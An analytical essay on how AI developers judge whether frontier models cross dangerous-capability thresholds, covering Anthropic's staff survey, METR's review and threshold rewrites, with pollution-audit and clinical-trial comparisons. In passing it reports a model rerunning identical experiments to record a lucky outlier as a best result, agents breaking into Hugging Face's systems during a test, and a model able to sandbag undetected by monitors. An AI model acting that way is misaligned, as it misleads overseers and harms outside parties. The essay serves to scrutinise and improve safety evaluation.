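Sample size is a weakness, but a smaller one. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had sincerely said no, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. A bigger survey would shrink that figure but wouldn't correct poor calibration if the staff share the same bias. METR based its doubts about calibration on its own randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. It was most sceptical of forecasts about how far better elicitation could push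 a model that the respondent hadn't used much. Anthropic asked for that kind of forecast from a group it had picked partly to include lighter users. The model's score on one task had also just more than doubled with a new scaffold.

METR's objection about acceleration is separate from the survey and in some ways more serious. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, no researcher's job would be fully automated. All 16 employees could then truthfully answer "no" even if AI progress had sped up enormously.

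Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It found the Risk Report's evidence for this inadequate, and wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had had only that evidence. Material that Anthropic shared privately, such as examples of the model's mistakes, helped somewhat, but METR still needed outside evidence. It had its own evaluations, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical. The months of public use are good evidence about the model, but they do little to justify the February decision because they came after the release.

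The terms of the review limit how much it can reassure outsiders. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive passages or veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and it let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto embarrassing. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. A reviewer may soften its language when the client can block publication, though this review isn't an obvious example, since METR told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate.

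### How much was at stake?

Anthropic had little to gain from keeping Opus 4.6 below this threshold. Crossing it would have required a security standard the company already applied to the model, and a report explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. When it released the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than that one, so that compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February. In terms of the previous section's shading example, the benefit B of staying below the threshold was small, so this case is weak evidence of deliberate shading.

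The episode is better evidence of the one-sided checking described in the previous section, which could turn five yes answers into none without anyone lying.

Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected more bluntly in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writing that Anthropic could no longer use its rule-out tests and "went forward anyway based on a survey of Anthropic employees", and adding "Yikes". He thought it was probably right to release the model under the protections Anthropic had chosen, but that the system for making such decisions had broken down. He considered every other developer's system worse.

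### The survey for Mythos Preview

Two months later Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic wrote that it suspected a clarifying discussion would lower these numbers, as it had the last time, but that it hadn't held one.

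This made the result easier to judge, because readers can see the raw answers and decide for themselves how far to discount them. Anthropic's own discount is still a guess that the answers overrated the model, and a dialogue with all 18 might also have found someone who had underrated it. METR's criticism may have influenced the change, since METR had sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March, two weeks before the Mythos Preview system card came out.

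Assuming that the one and the four were different people, 28% of respondents thought Mythos Preview was already a replacement or had at least a 50% chance of becoming one. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 31% before the follow-up, although Anthropic described Mythos Preview as far more capable. The two groups of staff differed, the available answers may have too, and with samples this small a few people's answers can hide a real rise. Still, a survey whose results barely change when a model improves that much is a poor way to detect whether the model has crossed a threshold.

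The survey also mattered less by then. Anthropic had replaced the entry-level threshold with the much higher one described earlier, and it treated the survey as consistent with its finding that Mythos Preview fell short. The main reason it gave for that finding was a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic considered this judgement well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to make clear to others.

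Anthropic still tried to convey the basis for its conclusion by publishing three examples of the model failing at research work. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. The examples are convincing evidence that the weaknesses exist, but they don't show how often the model did the same kind of work well, because Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems.

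METR could recount the answers to the Opus 4.6 survey and find the one that was missing. An officer's overall impression can't be checked that way, so independent access to the underlying material matters more. By August, Anthropic was seeing signs that its models' ability to carry out automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not done so when thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time.

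## What does the wider record of threshold decisions show?

The Opus 4.6 survey shaped one decision at one company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made many other threshold findings in 2025 and 2026, and not all of them favored release. Several times, a developer declared that a model had crossed a threshold, or assumed it had as a precaution. But none of those declarations prevented a model's release, and in the closest calls on novel biological weapons and automated AI research, developers judged the model to be below the threshold.

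The table lists the main findings. "Treated as crossed" means the developer applied the safeguards for a crossed threshold without establishing that the threshold had been crossed. For the first entry, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's report on the model.

| Model and date | Danger | Main evidence | Finding | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
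| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Hacking | Marked improvement on attack tasks | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level | Ruled out |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Biological and similar weapons | Six multiple-choice tests and open-ended probing | Only partial help with the key steps | Ruled out |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Known biological weapons | Four tests, with results at or above expert level on three | "On the cusp" of High | Ruled out |
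| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Known biological and similar weapons | Trials with people, expert attacks, automated tests | Crossing no longer possible to exclude | Treated as crossed |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Known biological and similar weapons | Weaker abilities than Opus 4 | Below the threshold | Ruled out |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Hacking | Precautionary judgement | High | Treated as crossed |
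| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automated AI research | Mainly the staff survey | Below the threshold | Ruled out |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Advice that could save even experts time | Hard to be confident either way | Treated as crossed |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Strong on published work, weak on new approaches | Below the threshold | Ruled out |
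| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Automated AI research | Progress above trend, which Anthropic put down to other causes | Below, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Ruled out |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Automated tests and a comparison with Mythos Preview | Below the threshold | Ruled out |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5, June 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed results from experts, trials and tests | Below, but "near the border" | Ruled out, and added safeguards |
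| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Automated AI research | Abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5 | Below the threshold | Ruled out |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Hacking | Working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | Critical | Ruled in |

### Two verdicts on similar models

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it wrote that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which is the capability that defines the High threshold. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It said o3 scored so high on one that the test was approaching saturation, where it can no longer measure improvement. On the other three, o3 matched human experts or beat them by a wide margin. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores meant "on the cusp",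 or what score would have meant the model had reached the threshold.

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and made the opposite decision. Its threshold was similar, covering models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, and it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step.

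The two companies' models were probably similar in ability. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes o4-mini as broadly as capable as Opus 4, and OpenAI covered o4-mini and o3 in the same system card. The different verdicts may therefore reflect different burdens of proof. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), since October 2024 the company had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, whereas OpenAI's framework called for a holistic judgement.

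Suppose staff at both companies estimate a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A company that asks whether a crossing is more likely than not will rule it out and won't have to add safeguards. A company that asks whether it can be confident there was no crossing will have to add them, even though neither company biased its estimate.

The o3 finding is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. The scores were strong and the verdict was favourable, but the reasoning connecting them was missing. Still, OpenAI didn't ignore the warning. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts.

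### Moving the threshold instead of the estimate

In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading of its threshold, Mythos Preview already gave "significant help" with novel weapons. It said it would probably revise the wording to match its intentions, and it did so seven weeks later. The revision makes several changes, not all of which make the threshold harder to reach.

| Part of the threshold | Wording in April 2026 | Wording from 26 May 2026 | Effect |
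|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help in making and using a weapon | A substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to use | Harder to cross |
| People receiving help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Mixed: more money, perhaps less expertise |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Easier to cross |

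Anthropic called the change a "clarification" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, but wrote in its public log of policy updates that the change "revises" the threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz prefers the second description, and in *Claude Opus 4.8* he calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass and a weakening of the policy, because help that falls short of replacing a top specialist no longer counts. "Strictly" goes too far, since a weapon no worse than COVID-19 now counts and previously didn't. But he is right about the main effect. A model could double the speed of an expert team without replacing anybody on it, and that help would no longer count.

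Anthropic has evidence that its strict reading of "significantly help" predates Mythos Preview. An earlier version of its policy referred to raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. The company cited that language in April when it explained what it had tried to measure. But someone who read only the policy in force that April could not have known that "significantly help" meant so much.

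For a single model, raising a threshold has the same effect as lowering the estimate, but a raised threshold also applies to later models. Suppose a developer's next four models score 52, 54, 57 and 61 against a threshold of 50. Understating the first score as 49 clears only that model, while raising the threshold to 60 clears the first three and leaves every recorded score accurate.

Anyone can also check a published change to a threshold by applying the old and new wording to the same evidence and seeing whether the verdict changes, whereas an outsider usually can't detect a skewed estimate without repeating the tests. An unannounced change of interpretation is harder to catch than a rewrite because the text stays the same.

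The last is that a threshold can be wrong in a way that justifies moving it. An estimate should match the facts, so there is no good reason to move it away from the best evidence, but a threshold is a choice about how much danger should trigger a response, and people may learn that they chose badly. So it matters whether the developer changed its mind about the danger or only learned its model's score. With Mythos Preview, both happened together. Anthropic had a sensible argument that the old wording would catch harmless productivity gains, but it made that argument after the model had met the threshold as worded.

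*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a June 2026 critique, points out that a model that fails to reach a higher threshold may still have reached the lower one. Anthropic had defended rewriting the threshold by saying that its past arguments for ruling out that models had reached it would also work under the new wording. That may be true, but the doubtful cases are later models that fall between the two thresholds.

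Anthropic's May rewrite of the threshold may well have determined whether Mythos 5, released two weeks later on 9 June, met it. Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. The first finding is close to the April wording, although the April threshold also required harm far beyond COVID-19. The second means the model did not meet the May threshold. Anthropic had announced its plan to revise two months before the release, which counts against the suspicion that it rewrote the threshold to clear this particular model.

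The threshold for automated AI research has also moved. Before April 2026, "doubling the rate of progress" could have meant either that overall AI capabilities advanced twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic specified the first meaning on 2 April, five days before it published the Mythos Preview findings. The median answer in the Opus 4.6 staff survey was a doubling of the respondent's own productivity, which would already have met the threshold under the second meaning. Anthropic's choice is defensible, since people overestimate their own productivity gains and doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

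In July Anthropic ruled out another possible reading of the threshold. Suppose that progress would fall from ten points a year to five without AI tools, and that the tools bring it back to ten. AI would then have doubled the rate, but Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold because overall progress would not have sped up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and says that this has proved difficult to define.

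Not every revision has favoured release. Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for models that might pursue harmful goals of their own in high-stakes settings, and it believes the new version covers several of its past models. Crossing that threshold mainly obliges Anthropic to describe the model's abilities, the company's monitoring and the remaining risk, while the AI research threshold brings heavier duties, such as ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of critical development work. One would expect this pattern if the burden of these duties influenced the wording, but the pattern rests on a handful of revisions, each with a plausible technical reason.

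### What did a crossing cost the developer?

Developers have less reason to hide that a model has crossed a threshold when they can still release it. The declarations so far are therefore weaker evidence of unbiased judgement than they first appear, though making them did have some downside for developers.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to use programs called classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous requests, and to better protect the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run it. It released the model and switched on these protections at the same time. OpenAI likewise launched GPT-5.3-Codex while treating it as High, and strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each later launch. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert threshold, the company sped up its work on safeguards and began putting its response plan in place. Google thought revisions in the following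 months might reach the critical level.

These steps took effort, and Anthropic accepted them in May 2025 even though it could have called Opus 4 "on the cusp". A developer looking for the least demanding conclusion it could defend would have done that. Ho and Berg concluded that the available evidence largely justified Anthropic's caution.

Astra was a harder case. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, which would have made the score misleading, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public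 more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Checking could become one-sided when evaluators look for an innocent explanation of an alarming score. In this case, OpenAI tested the explanation on new material and reported that the ability was real. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser. Astra escaped the restricted environment that normally contains malicious web pages and ran commands on the computer itself.

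The timing also counts in OpenAI's favour. On 7 August, before all the required protections were in place, it said that it could not rule out Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. It later wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. After launch it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities and monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, which took significant computing power according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

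Not all of this resulted from the finding that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company would have tightened its controls whatever it decided about Astra. The incident also increased the risk to OpenAI's reputation if it claimed, implausibly, that Astra was not Critical. The finding didn't delay the release by long, since OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

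OpenAI could release Astra because its framework allows release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This shifted the pressure for a favorable result onto the safety evaluation. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also has other safeguards in case it fails to refuse. But there is no published threshold for judging whether 91.5% is enough, or whether 85% would have delayed the launch. A developer that is careful to declare a dangerous ability can still be lenient in judging the safeguards meant to offset it.

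Anthropic's most expensive decision in the period was to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, and it didn't follow from a threshold. The company gave up sales because of the model's hacking abilities, which suggests that it will accept large costs for safety. But the decision doesn't show whether Anthropic would find that a model had crossed a threshold if that finding obliged it to withhold the model.

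Cases where a developer ruled out a threshold crossing need the same scrutiny. Anthropic avoided less by ruling one out for Mythos 5 than the verdict implies. A crossing would have required protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 across a wider range of biological uses, and policy recommendations on the most worrying routes to a weapon. Anthropic added much of that protection anyway. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, passes advanced biology requests to a weaker model, and only vetted users get the full abilities.

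The rule-out did spare Anthropic an awkward comparison with its own advice. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry secure models past this threshold well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing them, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard if others don't. In the Mythos 5 system card, it admitted that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights. If Anthropic had declared that the model crossed the threshold, that admission would have meant it was falling short of its own recommendation.

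Thresholds had more force under Anthropic's earlier policy, which could have required a pause. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that keeping that model at AI Safety Level 3 was "a non-trivial decision" and that Anthropic was working on the protections for the next level. Shading the judgment toward release would produce close calls like this one, but so would honest evaluation as a developer's models approached a threshold from below.

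The strongest evidence of unbiased judgement would be a finding that kept a finished model off the market for months because no adequate safeguard existed. None of the declarations in the table did that, though OpenAI's announcement of 7 August comes closest.

### Did the reports support the findings?

In the critique mentioned earlier, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that AI companies mostly did not explain how their evaluation scores led to their verdicts. He objected to this more than to any single verdict. OpenAI, for instance, said that its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been too high. Google gave results from six multiple-choice biology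 tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't establish that Sonnet 4 was safe.

Anthropic published numerical thresholds for many of its tests, but Stein-Perlman considered at least two of them absurd. Ho and Berg explain why one is puzzling. It comes from a trial of how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times that, or 125%. Nobody could have reached it unless scores could exceed 100%, and Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores.

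Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests failed to bring out their models' full abilities. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then later recalculated the figure as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Such gaps are far larger than the differences between successive models. He said he had picked these examples because they looked bad, so they don't show the average shortfall. Anthropic has cautioned that its scores on the research tasks aren't directly comparable with METR's.

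The best reply is that strong scores may be weak evidence of real-world risk. Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and found that multiple-choice and similar automatically graded tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached top scores on most of the public tests. But a model can answer questions about a laboratory procedure without being able to guide a beginner through carrying it out, and a would-be attacker also needs equipment and materials. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's critique defended Anthropic's high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that the tests don't require the long memory and continual learning that real work does.

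This reply explains why a high score doesn't prove danger, but it doesn't justify ruling danger out. Ho and Berg observe that low scores on these tests are reassuring and that high scores are ambiguous. If so, a developer whose model scores high can't use the tests to rule out the danger and needs some other argument. It could argue that beginners would still fail in the laboratory, and test that claim with a supervised trial. OpenAI offered no such explanation for o3. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed the threshold because the tests could no longer rule that out, a decision that followed more directly from the evidence.

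Another defence is that some details need to stay secret, because publishing a detailed scoring guide for a weapons test could help somebody build a weapon. Ho and Berg accept this in part, but they note that companies also left out harmless details, such as the range of a score or who carried out the expert attacks. They add that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, so they suggest placing more trust in outside evaluators.

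Four of the eight developers in their survey, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had also apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risks. A table of suspicious estimates can't include companies that report no estimate, so the record contains the most information about the developers that disclosed the most.

Later reports have addressed some of these criticisms. The Mythos 5 system card lists the strongest evidence for and against the model having crossed the threshold, so readers who disagree with the verdict can see exactly where. In one exercise, three pairs led by general biologists and three led by plant disease specialists used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. Six pairs are too few to be sure, since generalists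 would take the top two places one time in five even if all the pairs were equally good. As evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic cited the model's shortage of new ideas and its habit of carrying out plans after spotting flaws in them.

One of Anthropic's reasons for the verdict looks weak. The company discounted the good results partly because getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes a lot of skill in science and AI. But the new threshold describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and such a team could presumably hire someone who knows how to use the model.

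Comparisons with people have also improved. Anthropic now compares its models' results in designing genetic sequences with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market, and gives experts' average score on a virology test. OpenAI published the definition of Critical alongside the evidence that Astra met it. It also reported unfavorable results, including one that future rule-outs will have to account for: when told to underperform on tests, Astra could do so without its monitors detecting it.

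Developers have largely not met Stein-Perlman's request to say what would change their minds. Anthropic labels certain scores "notable", but such a score doesn't determine its conclusion. Mythos 5 got 0.56 on the virology test, more than twice the experts' 0.221, and Anthropic treated the model's automated results on known weapons as one indicator among several. For novel weapons, Anthropic specifies no combination of results that would mean a model had crossed the threshold.

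Elicitation is still hard to judge from outside, although Anthropic now describes giving its models tools, removing their tendency to refuse and revising prompts after failures. After releasing Opus 4.8, the company discovered that faulty tool calls had affected some of the model's biology tests. The corrected scores were only slightly different, but a larger fault could also have gone unnoticed before the release.

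Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.8 also relied on an earlier one. It ran only automated biology tests on the model, without expert attacks or trials with people, because Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged to be below the threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on parts of two tests. On one measure of the ability to design DNA that evades gene suppliers' screening, it scored 0.457 to Mythos Preview's 0.088. Mythos Preview scored higher on most other measures, though often only slightly, so the comparison is reasonable as a general guide. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it found less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. This approach saves time, but if Anthropic underestimated the stronger model, its decision to clear the weaker one rests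 on the same mistake.

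## Do estimates bunch at thresholds where the truth can be checked?

Nobody knows the true capabilities of the models in that record, so outsiders can't tell which of the developers' close calls were biased. Factory pollution is easier to check, because a second team can repeat the reading at the same chimney. When economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, they found that auditors had reported most factories as just under the legal limit for one pollutant, although most were over it. A study of clinical trials found much less distortion at the threshold for statistical significance, so a conflict of interest doesn't always produce bunching.

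### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for filing false reports.

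*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings. A bad reading could hurt a plant, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study.

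To learn the true levels, the researchers hired technical staff from engineering colleges to make unannounced visits, called "back-checks", usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The staff measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. The table compares the audit and back-check readings for particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney smoke, at plants under the ordinary system. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

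| Reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| From 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

The share of readings well below the limit is nearly the same in both columns, so the auditors' extra readings just inside the limit should, on balance, have been over it. This is the pile-up we would expect from the earlier shading example.

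The back-checkers also found more very low readings than the auditors reported, so dishonesty about breaches doesn't fully explain the misreporting. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure a plant's pollution. Careless testing can therefore add to a cluster near a threshold, even at plants that comply with the limit.

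The distortion across all pollutants was smaller but still large. About 56% of the back-check readings were within the limits, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher.

The back-checkers did not find the same cluster. They would have found it if plants had cut their pollution just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. Plants may have run more cleanly on audit days, which they knew in advance, and this could explain some of the gap between the two sets of readings. But plants in the reformed system described below also knew their audit dates, and most of the gap disappeared there, so false reporting is the better explanation for most of it.

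### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a reform on 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to a new system and leaving 240 in the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Back-checkers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.

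In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a reduction of about 80%. Some bunching remained, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks of the same group. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

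About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

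The regulator's habits probably explain this. It ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report, but auditors hid small breaches anyway, presumably because lying had almost no consequences for them. In the shading example's terms, B was small for those plants, but c was close to zero. The modest penalties for crossing many AI thresholds therefore offer only limited reassurance if nobody re-measures the result.

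Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment measures only the combined effect of its parts. The sample was too small to test them separately. The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution in the reformed group then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so another change at the same time could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system after a back-checker had visited one of their clients.

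The parts may also depend on each other. An auditor could collect a higher fee without measuring anything if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to please the plants that might rehire them. Random assignment alone wouldn't ensure that the fee covered the cost of the work. These are economic arguments, not experimental findings, but they are a reason to doubt that one part alone would achieve most of the benefit.

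*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) also reports a parallel experiment that increased government inspections from roughly two to four per plant each year. The regulator cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly in the preliminary analysis.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the audit reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, using assumptions they call strong. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to their later research summary. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

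### How a bunching test works

A bunching test compares the number of results on either side of a threshold. If nobody is manipulating the results, their density (the share of results per unit of the scale) should usually change smoothly, so two equally narrow bands just below and just above the threshold should hold about the same number of results.

Suppose 60 scores fall within one point of a threshold, 40 of them on the side that permits release. If each score had an even chance of falling on either side, a split at least that favourable would occur less than 1% of the time. If there were six scores and four were on the permitting side, the proportion would be the same, but a split at least that favourable would occur 34% of the time.

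Counting is crude when the density slopes steeply near the threshold. A better test fits a curve to the results on each side and compares the heights of the two curves where they meet the threshold T:

gap = f(T), estimated from the permitting side − f(T), estimated from the other side.

A gap too large to be chance shows that something happens at the threshold, but not what causes it. An investigator must still rule out real differences in what people submitted. For example, a developer that trains a model until it refuses 95% of harmful requests, and then stops, will create a real cluster just above 95%. Dropping weak candidates before the official test will also leave a gap below 95%, even if the developer reports every score accurately.

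Repeating the measurements independently can distinguish real clusters from those produced by false reporting, because only real clusters appear in both sets of readings. The same comparison works for school exams if someone re-marks the papers.

### Clinical trials

Drug companies can also gain a great deal by getting a result past a threshold. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the trial if the drug were no better or worse than what it was compared with. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. P-hacking means repeatedly changing the data or the analysis until a result passes that threshold.

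Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, examined 12,621 p-values from 4,977 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. They compared phase II trials, which are usually small, with the larger phase III trials that regulators mainly rely on when deciding whether to approve a drug. To make the area around the threshold easier to study, they converted each p-value into a score z:

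z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ used earlier for the bell curve. Stronger results have higher z scores, and a p-value of 5% corresponds to 1.96.

Adda and colleagues found no spike just above the significance threshold of 1.96 for any group of sponsors, so companies did not seem to be nudging near misses over it. Published research looks worse. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used text-mining to search for p-hacking and concluded that it was widespread, though its effect was probably weak compared with the real effects under study. Adda and colleagues suggest that journal editors may explain part of the difference, because they can favour significant results and a registry doesn't.

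Phase III trials by smaller companies showed a statistically significant jump at 1.96. The surplus of good results continued well above the threshold instead of forming a narrow spike. That pattern fits companies leaving out some failed results better than companies adjusting close ones. The trials' secondary outcomes, where less money is at stake, showed no such jump.

Adda and colleagues removed Colgate-Palmolive's trials because the company had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently to mean "0.05 or less". This reporting error would have put a large spike right at the threshold, which could have created a false alarm.

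Companies often abandon a drug after a poor phase II trial, which could explain another pattern that looked suspicious at first. Among industry trials, the share of significant results rose from 46% in phase II to 71% in phase III, while it stayed at about 35% for universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors. Suppose 45 of 100 phase II trials succeed, and companies continue with 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures. That leaves 27 successes and 11 failures. If every drug then repeats its earlier result, 71% of the phase III trials will succeed without anyone hiding or changing results.

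To estimate the effect of this selective continuation, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They calculated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result, then used that relationship to predict the phase III results. For the ten largest companies, selective continuation explained all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point increase in the share of significant results from phase II to phase III, and the remainder could have been due to chance. For smaller companies, it left 18.4 of 25.8 points unexplained.

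That remainder doesn't measure cheating, because the prediction assumes that a drug does about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. Larger trials can detect a real effect more easily, which would raise the share of significant results without any cheating. Lucky phase II results also tend not to repeat, which would lower the share.

The trial evidence is also weaker than the Gujarat evidence in one respect, because nobody independently remeasured the drugs' effects. The lack of a spike is evidence against manipulation right at the threshold, but an error that made every drug look slightly better wouldn't have created a spike.

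### Would the test work on AI evaluations?

An investigator would first need many comparable scores close to a threshold. If shading made a close score twice as likely to land on the permitting side as on the other, the investigator would need about 60 close scores for an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer that produced five a year would take twelve years to produce that many. Duflo and colleagues had 566 pairs of readings from the comparison group alone. The table in the previous section lists only 14 findings, spread across three developers and several dangers, and most don't rest on a single score.

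Pooling different tests could help. Duflo and colleagues combined pollutants by measuring how many standard deviations each reading was from that pollutant's limit. AI developers could do the same if they fixed a pass mark for every test in advance and published every result. But a model's scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, so ten tests of one model provide less information than one test of each of ten models.

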